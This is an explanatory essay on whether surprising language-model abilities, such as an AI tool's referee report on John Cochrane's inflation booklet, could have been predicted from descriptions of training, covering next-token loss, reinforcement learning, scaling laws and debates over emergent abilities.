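# Could a surprising AI ability have been predicted from a technical explanation given beforehand?

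## What the question asks and how the test works

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. Developers make them by training a network of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. These programs have gone on to pass professional exams, write software and comment on research papers. Some people who watch this happen say that anyone who understood the training should have expected it. Others, often people who have not watched it, say that the training makes these abilities impossible. Both groups are making a claim about what a person should expect after hearing a technical explanation, which is an account of how a system was built and trained that leaves out what it turned out to do. One can test such a claim by giving people the explanation and asking them, before they see the system work, for the probability that it will have a given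 ability.

In *Refine*, the economist John Cochrane (2026) described the kind of surprise that raises this question. He had submitted a draft of an 80-page booklet on inflation to Refine, an AI tool that reviews academic papers, and he ranked its report in the top 5% of those he had read in 40 years as an economist. One comment concerned his central argument, that inflation began in early 2021 when people learned that the government would not repay a good part of its deficits. According to the comment, the draft treated the inflation itself as evidence of that change in belief and needed dated, independent evidence. Refine also found a misplaced minus sign in the solution of a differential equation. Cochrane wrote, "I don't know how you get here from 'predict the next word.'"

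That remark is honest, but it is easy to read too much into it. Cochrane was saying, after the event, that he could not connect the explanation he had with the result. He did not say what odds he would have given the day before. His explanation was also only four words long and left out much of how such a tool is made.

### How developers train a language model

Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* illustrates the basic procedure with a sentence by Virginia Woolf: "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things." The network receives the first word and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The correct next word is "freedom". The training procedure measures how far the probability of "freedom" was from 1, adjusts the network's numbers slightly to raise that probability, and moves on to "depends". In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of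 words.

The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

and developers average it over a large amount of text. A model that gave "freedom" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At 25% the loss is 1.39, and at 1% it is 4.61. Training lowers the average. Nothing in the formula mentions grammar, economics or differential equations.

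The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes this first stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model". Developers then train the base model further. They show it worked examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward sometimes comes from people's preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Finally, developers may add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and leads it through a task in steps.

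Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, shows how a model behaves before the later stages of training. She gave the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. In ordinary text, an answer does not usually follow a question, so a model that only continues text is unlikely to supply one. GPT-2 is also small and weak, as Piper admits, so her example does not separate the effect of missing training from the effect of size.

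Piper concludes that today's chat systems are no longer simply next-token predictors. A commenter under her article replies that they all are at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. Both are partly right. A finished model still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, but later training no longer scores it on resemblance to existing text. "Predict the next word" therefore describes the form of the output better than it describes what the developers were optimising for.

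Refine also has a layer of software around its models. Balsinde (2025), in *Modern AI For Economics Research*, summarises a talk by Ben Golub, the Northwestern economist who co-founded the company, and credits the depth of the comments to "specialized orchestration and domain-tuned workflows", which roughly means software that directs models through the work of reviewing. This layer probably doesn't resolve Cochrane's puzzle. The economist Arnold Kling, in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled*, asked Claude Opus 4.6, a general model on a $20-a-month plan, for a referee's report on the same booklet. Claude could fetch only the first four chapters, but it still produced a criticism of the evidence for the theory that Kling judged to be on a par with Refine's. This comparison rests on one booklet and one person's judgement, and Kling leaves open how much the special tool adds. It does suggest that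 the general model accounts for most of the gap between the four words and the result.

### The test

The test has four steps.

1. Fix a date.
2. Fix an ability, with a pass mark: which task, under what conditions, at what rate of success, and who decides.
3. Fix a technical explanation that was available on that date.
4. Ask a judge for the probability that the system passes, once before the explanation, once after it, and once more after a demonstration.

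The pass mark needs to be chosen carefully, because a sensible judge could give different versions of it quite different probabilities. For paper review there are at least three candidates. Cochrane's is a report in the top 5% of those he has read. Balsinde's summary has a report at the level of a better-than-average PhD student. In Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026), Golub offers a third, which is that Refine finds problems in at least a third of papers already refereed at top journals. Golub's version is the closest to one that could be scored, although he has a stake in the answer, and it would still need a rule for what counts as a real problem and a limit on false alarms.

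If an ability is described vaguely, people can also take credit for predicting a similar one. In an essay for Chicago Booth, Cochrane likened education to the training of a language model, and thought that a bot trained on his own writings would probably answer questions much as he does. He drew this fairly confident expectation from a description of the training, but it concerns imitation, which is a different task from finding the weak point in his argument.

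Many researchers fix the pass mark with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, leading models score over 80% on one set of graduate-level science questions. Benchmarks make step 2 easy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many are out of date, cover a narrow set of tasks, or contain questions that also appeared in the training data. It also warns that good scores before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A judge may therefore be right to give a system a 90% chance of passing the benchmark but only a 20% chance of doing the actual job.

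Suppose a judge starts at 2%, rises to 6% after hearing the explanation, and goes to 98% after seeing the ability demonstrated. To compare the two changes, we have to convert the probabilities to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds are about 0.020 (0.02/0.98) at the start, about 0.064 (0.06/0.94) after the explanation, and 49 (0.98/0.02) after the demonstration. The explanation multiplied the odds by about 3, and the demonstration by about 770.

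These factors are likelihood ratios. A factor of 770 means that the judge considers such a demonstration 770 times as likely from a system that has the ability as from one that lacks it and got there by luck, by a trick, or by having met the test material in training. That is a judgment about the demonstration, and it should not depend on what the judge believed beforehand. One can therefore hold it fixed and vary the effect of the explanation:

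| Before | Explanation multiplies odds by | After explanation | Demonstration multiplies odds by | After demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 6% | 770 | 98% |
| 2% | 49 | 50% | 770 | 99.9% |
| 2% | 1/20 | 0.1% | 770 | 44% |

The judges in the top two rows end up with almost the same opinion, so nobody could tell from those final opinions which of them had found the explanation informative. Only the number in the middle column shows the difference, and people seldom write that number down in ordinary life. In the bottom row, a person who really thought the chance was one in a thousand should still be more doubtful than not after the demonstration, and should be checking whether it was a trick. If that person goes straight to 98%, either the demonstration was much stronger evidence than a factor of 770 or the one in a thousand was never a considered estimate.

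### Two claims the test can check

Someone who already knows that the ability appeared cannot reliably judge whether they would have expected it. Because of hindsight bias, people who know an outcome tend to find it more foreseeable than people who don't, so even a sincere estimate made afterward is unreliable. Two alternatives are to check what the person wrote beforehand or to ask similar people who do not know the result. If those people hear the explanation and put the chance of the ability at 6%, then the explanation did not make the ability expected for people of that kind. Someone who says "I would have expected it" may still be right about themselves, since they may reason better than the people asked or may have known something the explanation left out.

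If the stand-ins give an ability a 70% chance, that supports the claim only if they don't give 70% to everything. Someone who expects every ability will have expected all the ones that arrived, so the questions must also include abilities that developers promised but did not deliver, mixed in so that the judge cannot tell which are which.

The opposite claim is that a system built like that cannot do it. Piper quotes a June 2025 article in *The Atlantic* in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The test cannot assess this claim as it stands, because the claim gives no standard for deciding whether a model understands something. Harper could watch Refine catch a sign error and still hold the same view, so the claim does not predict what the tools will do. But according to Piper, Harper has offered the article as a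 rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment, and it can only serve as one if it implies something about the tasks AI can do.

One well-checked success refutes the claim that an AI system cannot do a particular task, and shows that the explanation behind the claim did not justify so much certainty. People who enjoy seeing a sceptic refuted tend to conclude that there were also good grounds to expect the ability, but the success does not show this. If a system has not yet done the task, that does little to prove that it cannot.

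The judge who gives 6% disagrees with both speakers, because that judge is far from either expecting the ability or ruling it out. The ability's arrival doesn't prove this judge wrong, since about six of every hundred things to which a well-calibrated person gives 6% should happen. Scoring a judge takes many questions, so a single striking case, including Cochrane's, can only serve as an illustration.

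### How much the explanation contains

To interpret a judge's answer, we need to know which explanation the judge heard. The thinnest explanation gives only the training objective, as Cochrane's four words do (and they give only the first part of it). Gundersen points out that today's leading models have conceptually the same objective as a network that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003. That network considered only a few preceding words at a time, and seven years later simple counts of short word sequences were still the practical standard. A judge who hears only the objective therefore cannot distinguish the 2003 network from a model that wrote a good referee's report. Gundersen remarks that if we did not already know next-word prediction worked, "we might doubt that it would". *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody knows which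 advanced abilities can or cannot arise from training on this objective. In this test, that corresponds to a factor somewhere near 1. Whether the training method implies more than this is disputed.

A fuller explanation also covers how large the network is, how much text and computing power went into it, what the text contained, and what later training followed. Cochrane offered this kind of explanation for one comment, which raised a question of cause and effect that his draft had not stressed. He guessed that the model had picked it up from earlier controversies over his theory in its training text. This is plausible as an explanation after the fact. The same information, given to a judge in advance, might raise the estimate for that comment a good deal, but it would raise the estimate much less for the sign error, which was in his own draft.

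The test can also include results from smaller or earlier models. Because these results come from other systems, they do not reveal whether the system in question has the ability. They can also mislead, as Piper's session with GPT-2 would have lowered most people's estimate for any later system with the same first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, which implies that results from smaller models do not always show what later models will be able to do.

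The most detailed explanations include findings about a model's internal mechanism. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes how a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied the way the model predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already holds. The team found that Claude represents the count as a position along a helical curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by what amounts to rotating such curves. Alexander argues that the training objective does not describe the mechanism that training produces. But researchers can look inside a model only once it exists, and this team was explaining something it already knew the model did. Such an explanation will rarely be available before an ability is first demonstrated, and when it is, it may come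 so close to showing the ability that it counts as a demonstration itself.

### When, and by whom

An AI system is always at least as likely to gain an ability someday as to gain it by a given date. A judge can consistently give a 60% chance that AI will someday write a first-rate referee's report and a 6% chance that it will do so by February 2026. If it does so by then, the judge can truthfully say both "I expected this" and "I am astonished". Claims that AI can't do something may also concern either a particular time or all time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including carrying out projects of several days independently and solving problems that need novel insight. It draws on evidence published before December 2025 and expects further progress, so its list describes systems at a particular time, whereas Harper's "will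 not" covers all future dates.

Over a long enough period, the system itself also changes. The same report finds that earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. Someone who doubted years ago that a bigger text predictor would do advanced mathematics was therefore judging a different explanation from the one that fits today's systems. How far this excuses the doubt depends on whether that person doubted only bigger text predictors or any system that starts out as one.

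The answer also depends on whether the question is what this person could have predicted or what anyone could have. A low estimate from an economist who has heard four words is little evidence of what a specialist could have worked out from the scores of earlier models. One specialist's correct prediction is weaker evidence than it appears if a thousand others were guessing, unless the method was written down beforehand and works on other cases. "Anyone" also includes people who have already seen the ability. Cochrane wrote that tools of this kind were already familiar to most of his colleagues. Balsinde reports testimonials, given by December 2025, in which the economists Omer Tamuz and Drew Fudenberg said that Refine detects subtle mathematical errors. The test's date could therefore be the day before Cochrane sent in his draft if the question is about him, but it would have to be before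 those testimonials if the question is about the profession.

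## Arguments from the training method to what a model can do

The shortest explanation a judge can hear gives only the training objective, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some argue that a program that predicts text well enough must acquire the abilities that produced the text, while others argue that a program that only predicts the next word can never acquire them. If either argument worked as its supporters use it, a judge could answer the test's question with near certainty before anyone had built the system.

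### Why prediction might require ability

Much text records the outcome of something outside the text, such as a calculation, a court case or a chemical reaction. Someone who can work out the outcome can predict the record better than someone who can't. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. To predict the next token well, he said, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so he thought a good enough predictor could deduce those too. Patel had asked whether such a predictor could ever surpass people. Sutskever thought it might, because you could ask it what a person of great insight would do, and it could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data to someone who never existed.

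Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, took up the same question in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short scrambled string. Computing the string is easy, but with a good function it is practically impossible to recover the text from it. Anyone can write a web page that lists such strings, each followed by its original text, by choosing the texts first. But a program that predicts the page from left to right reaches each string before its text, so it has to recover the text from the string to predict what follows. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to write down what happened, but a predictor would have to work it out in advance.

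*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a more everyday version of the argument. Doctors who know nothing about a new disease can still note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. But a reader of those notes would need something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably.

In *Six intuitions about large language models*, Jason Wei, who was a researcher at OpenAI, treats next-word prediction as an enormous number of small tasks at once. Completing "The capital of Denmark is" requires knowledge, and completing "3 + 8 + 4 =" requires arithmetic. The overall loss is a weighted average over all these tasks, so when it falls, the model must have improved at some of them. Wei marks one task, predicting the word "relies" in an example sentence, as possibly impossible, so he doesn't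 claim that every word can teach the model something.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed the argument furthest in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote it in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model 117 times the size of GPT-2. The hypothesis is that once developers have a network design that works at any size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour by training larger networks on more data, without inventing a new mechanism for each ability.

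Gwern explains why this might work by describing what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character (using base-2 logarithms and counting characters instead of tokens). A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this to about 5, and learning to spell and punctuate brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People achieve roughly 0.7. The later gains are tiny. In his example sentence, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that someone in the story is dead lowers it by far less. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that fixing the last remaining errors takes reasoning and knowledge of the world.

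### How a fall in loss could produce a skill

We can use the sentence "The hall has 17 rows of 23 seats, so it holds 391 people" as an example. For simplicity, we assume that "391" is a single token and that, in the first three stages below, the model divides its probability evenly among the numbers it has not ruled out.

| What the model has learned | Numbers still possible | Probability of 391 | Loss on this token |
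|---|---|---|---|
| A three-digit number comes next | 900 | 0.11% | 6.80 |
| The answer lies between 300 and 499 | 200 | 0.5% | 5.30 |
| It also ends in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21 | 20 | 5% | 3.00 |
| How to do the whole multiplication | almost certainly one | 95% | 0.05 |

Each row has a lower loss than the one above it. Training makes many small adjustments that lower the loss, so here it can move a model gradually from guessing to multiplying.

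A model could also reach the bottom row by memorising the answers. A large network could store answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a general method eventually takes less space than a list of answers. Gwern expects a network to memorise first and then switch to the general method after enough examples, perhaps abruptly, because the simplest thing that predicts so much arithmetic "just is arithmetic".

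This would barely change the average loss. If one token in every million ends a calculation like this one, reducing the loss on those tokens from 3.00 to 0.05 lowers the average by about 0.000003. A developer who watched only the average would not notice that the model had learned to multiply, and slightly better guesses about football scores could lower it by the same amount. Wei reports that across 200 tasks, performance improved smoothly on some, suddenly on others, and not at all on others.

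### Which ability, and when

Yudkowsky's hash example has no equivalent of the middle rows of the table. Cryptographers design hash functions so that a nearly right guess looks no better than a random one, so a model with half a code-breaking method would predict no better than a model with none. One commenter under his post expects a model in this position to produce a meaningless hash followed by unrelated text.

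Anyone who used the argument as a forecast would therefore have predicted abilities that never appeared. Breaking hashes, factoring huge numbers and multiplying would all lower a model's loss, but of these, language models have learned only multiplication. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT obviously wouldn't manage the factoring. Another commenter compared the situation to people trying to predict winning lottery numbers, whose strong incentive to succeed tells us almost nothing about whether they can. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. The argument works as a rebuttal of that claim, but it can't be used to estimate how far any particular model will get.

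The argument can also fail where the underlying process is easy to compute. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, with the positions of the planets as tokens. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions capture) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law of gravitation to predict the orbits. They searched for a formula that fitted its answers, but the resulting formulas were nonsense and differed across five samples of solar systems.

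The same team found something similar with the board game Othello. Models asked to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often got it wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. The models had learned as much of the board as they needed for prediction. The same may be true for the planets, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and the ellipse is enough to find where a planet goes next.

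Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, obtained both kinds of model by changing the design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, their model learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it learned to represent forces. The same objective, predicting a planet's next position, led to different internal methods depending on design details that the objective doesn't specify. These results show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a model of the underlying process, but the networks were small and had a single purpose, so we can't infer from them how often large language models predict accurately without such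 a model.

Gwern doubted the argument because training might require more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different network design, or might go on absorbing facts without ever reaching reasoning. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never struck him as convincing. Before GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), he had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion. He asked whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of." He could extrapolate the loss from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates it to computing power. A thousand times the computation would lower the loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24, but he wrote "I don't know" about what abilities that would bring.

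A judge can therefore accept the argument and still give a low probability. Suppose the judge is certain that a model with human-level loss could write a good referee's report, but gives only a 10% chance that any model will reach that loss within five years, and a 5% chance that a model which falls short could write the report anyway. The total is 14.5% (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05). Another judge who accepts the same argument might give an 80% chance of reaching that loss, and we can't tell from the training objective alone which of them is right. To find out whether anyone did better in practice, we have to look at what people wrote at the time, including the blogger nostalgebraist and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

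### "It only predicts the next word"

People usually make the opposite argument in one sentence: "The model only predicts the next word, so it cannot do X." The full argument has three premises.

1. The system learned by predicting the next word.
2. A system that learned in this way can only compute which words tend to go together.
3. Doing X takes more than that.

Premise 1 was true of GPT-3, and premise 3 sounds true of many tasks. People who make the argument usually leave out premise 2, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

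Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten argues against this missing premise by comparing models to human brains. Evolution shaped the brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. A closer parallel, he argues, is predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On this account, a child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child has still learned addition. By the same reasoning, premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1.

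Alexander's comparison shows that the inference is invalid, but it gives no reason to expect any particular ability. Evolution selected jellyfish and mathematicians by the same criterion, so a judge who knew only that criterion would have had little reason to expect mathematics. The theory of predictive coding could also be wrong, although the evolutionary comparison doesn't depend on it.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects to the word "just". We could equally call a language model a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic. People who prefer "next-token predictor" presumably do so because it describes what the arithmetic accomplishes. The paper argues that, by the same reasoning, we should go a step further and describe what the predictions accomplish.

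A more direct check is to replace X with things that models already do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only on next-word prediction, and Gwern reports that it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from college entrance tests when given a few examples in its prompt. Later systems have gone further, and Kling's general-purpose chatbot criticised the evidence in Cochrane's booklet about as well as the specialised tool did. The conclusion is false when X is any of these abilities, so at least one premise must be false.

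A defender could instead give up premise 3 and say that arithmetic and anagrams turned out to need only word associations. This would rescue the argument but leave it unable to rule anything out. If multiplying numbers and criticising an economist's evidence can both turn out to be word association, nobody can know in advance that the next X will require more.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts the slogan as a description of how developers train base models, but not as a complete account of the finished product. Lin suggests asking instead how the model's behaviour changes when it has tools, or when it can act and see the results, and these changes can be measured.

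### Limits that people can check

A stronger version of the sceptical argument uses the training objective to predict a specific weakness. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A network that learns by predicting internet text becomes sensitive to how common different sequences of words are, so they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where that likelihood should not matter. They expected the likelihood of the question to have a smaller effect.

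Decoding a simple cipher is a task of this kind, because the rule is the same for every message. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

OpenAI then released o1, which it had trained specifically to reason. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. A related weakness, on rare versions of common tasks, almost disappeared. The model scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. However, a gap reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder. This was a less demanding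 test than the one in 2023, because they had given reasons beforehand why o1 might escape the old weaknesses and why it might keep them.

These findings are about how hard one task is relative to another. A judge who knew of them should lower the estimate for tasks with improbable answers, but the findings don't justify an estimate near zero, as o1's 47% shows.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) identifies a more serious failure. During ordinary training, a model always sees the correct earlier words of a text and never has to continue from its own mistakes, a practice called teacher forcing. The paper presents a straightforward task that models fail to learn, and traces the failure to teacher forcing rather than to the network design or to producing answers one word at a time. The paper also speculates that a model trained on thousands of novels might fail to learn plot twists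 for the same reason. The demonstrated failure is specific, and other researchers can try to reproduce it. But it is a limit of one training method, so it may not apply to a system whose developers have added another.

### Reinforcement learning changes the explanation

Developers have since added reinforcement learning on a very large scale. The model produces its own attempts at a problem, and the developers adjust it to increase

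average reward = sum, over all possible answers, of (probability the model gives that answer × reward for that answer)

For the question about the concert hall, the reward could be 1 for any answer that ends in 391 and 0 for all others. The model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 3 is 51, and that the total is 391. Those lines need not resemble anything in the pre-training text, as long as they lead to the right number. Wei explains that writing them helps because a model that has to answer immediately can do only a little computation first. Some tokens take a lot, such as the letter of the correct option when the question is a long arithmetic expression. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains models to write useful intermediate steps.

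Sutskever described the procedure in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). A model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the grade for that solution becomes the training signal for every step. He also said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, though he was going by what people had posted on Twitter. If that is roughly right, describing training as "predict the next word" leaves out the larger share of the computation.

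Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is therefore at best incomplete for the leading systems of 2025 and 2026. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that training only to predict the next word limits how intelligent a system can become, and that reinforcement learning may be one of the main changes that made o1 better at reasoning. A sceptic who already held this view could excuse some failed predictions, but not all. GPT-3 learned to do arithmetic without any reinforcement learning, so anyone who said that a text predictor could never do arithmetic was wrong even about models trained only to predict text.

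People who expected prediction to be enough don't deserve full credit either. An ability that appears only after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that more pre-training would have produced it. Sutskever was more careful in 2023 than his best-known sentence suggests. He expected the existing approach to go very far but thought that AI as general as a person would probably need a somewhat different one. He also expected "dedicated training" to help with multi-step reasoning.

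The fuller explanation is more useful to a judge than the old one because it singles out particular abilities. According to Sutskever, companies have teams that do nothing but build new tasks for reinforcement learning. A judge who hears that developers have trained a model on every programming-contest problem they could find has good reason to expect it to win programming contests, but less reason to expect it to do well at other kinds of programming. Sutskever compares such a model to a student who practises for contests for 10,000 hours and will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He also suspects that teams choose their training tasks with the published tests in mind, which would raise scores on those tests more than performance at work.

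Reinforcement learning on mathematics may also help explain how Refine found the sign error in Cochrane's draft, because an automatic check can grade a derivation. No such check exists for a criticism of an economic theory, such as the comment on his central argument.

Reinforcement learning does not replace what the model learned in pre-training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed models' token predictions much less than supervised fine-tuning did. In a case study of one reasoning question, reinforcement learning shifted only words that mattered to the logic, such as "define" and "add", whereas supervised fine-tuning shifted 390 tokens. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 was still sensitive to how likely a text is, and concluded that an analysis has to consider every kind of training a system has received. Outsiders often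 can't do that. OpenAI has not published the details of how o1 works, so McCoy and colleagues could only say that it had probably had substantial training in next-word prediction.

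## Predicting abilities from measurements of smaller models

Developers usually know much more about a planned model than its training objective, because they first train smaller models in the same way and measure them. A judge who receives those measurements can plot them against model size, draw a line through them, and extend it to the size of the planned model.

Such a line is stronger evidence if someone drew it before the result was known. In a forecast, the method and the prediction are on record before the result exists. In a retrodiction, researchers hide the scores of the stronger existing models, fit a formula to the weaker ones, and show that it would have predicted the hidden scores. The hidden scores don't enter the fit, but the researchers can still choose the formula, the tasks or the cut-off after seeing which choices work. If twenty independent methods each have a 10% chance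 of getting the right answer by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is 88%. Someone choosing a method beforehand would therefore have had reason to be less certain than a good retrodiction suggests.

### Extrapolating the loss

Extrapolation works best for the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to their results:

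loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because earlier words never fully determine the next one. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

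The constants depend on the text. For C4, a large collection of web pages, the fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives roughly E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the second term is about 0.35 and the third about 0.34, so the loss is 2.56. Larger models give these results:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation, relative to the first row | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
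|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.56 | 7.7% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4,900 | 2.02 | 13% |

No model of any size could get a loss below 1.87 on this text, which corresponds to a typical probability of 15%. Using nearly 5,000 times as much computation raises the typical probability from about 8% to 13%, but a judge can't determine from those two figures whether the larger model can add.

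DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to predict that the same amount of computation would produce a better model if it were used to train a network a quarter of the size on four times as much text. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Their forecast about how to use the computation was right, but it did not name an ability that Chinchilla would have and Gopher would lack.

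*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the same formula by fitting it to training runs that used less computation and comparing its predictions with the losses of runs that used more. Even these predictions of loss got worse as the gap in computation grew.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can predict a large model's loss but not which specific things it will be able to do. In their clearest example, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below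 30%, and the full model scored 60%.

They compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Similarly, the score on a single task can change quickly while the average loss barely changes, as in the earlier multiplication example.

Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can give a language model any input they like, so its developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. This is a more basic limit on extrapolation, because someone has to think of a task and test several models on it before there is a trend to extend.

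In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which is now the usual definition. Scores for such an ability stay near chance up to some model size, then rise well above chance. They listed more than twenty examples, including arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words. They inferred from their definition that nobody could have predicted these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

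One of their examples is the Word in Context test, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network design or the next-word objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which also predicts text from left to right. PaLM still failed the test with 62 billion parameters, but scored clearly above chance with 540 billion. GPT-3's developers knew the training method in detail and had scores from a series of smaller models, and both led them to suspect a limit that did not exist, though they offered their explanation only as a possibility.

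Flat scores across model sizes don't show that larger models will gain an ability. Wei and colleagues report that on dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models performed at chance. They call these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, and they may be right, but in 2022 the graphs for tasks that models would soon learn looked the same as the graphs for tasks they wouldn't.

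### Did the abilities change suddenly, or only the scores?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the marking scheme accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent of each other, then

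probability of a fully correct answer = p^10

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A rise in p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score in the middle column, while the smaller rise from 0.80 to 0.99 adds almost 80. The last column falls steadily as p rises, so a researcher who counted wrong tokens would have seen the small models improving all along.

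The size of the test matters too. A model with p = 0.50 would get one answer in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it would almost always score zero, and a researcher would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3 by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored each answer by how far it was from the correct one, instead of by exact matching, the sudden rise became gradual. When they kept exact matching but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact matching, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise.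 They then made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

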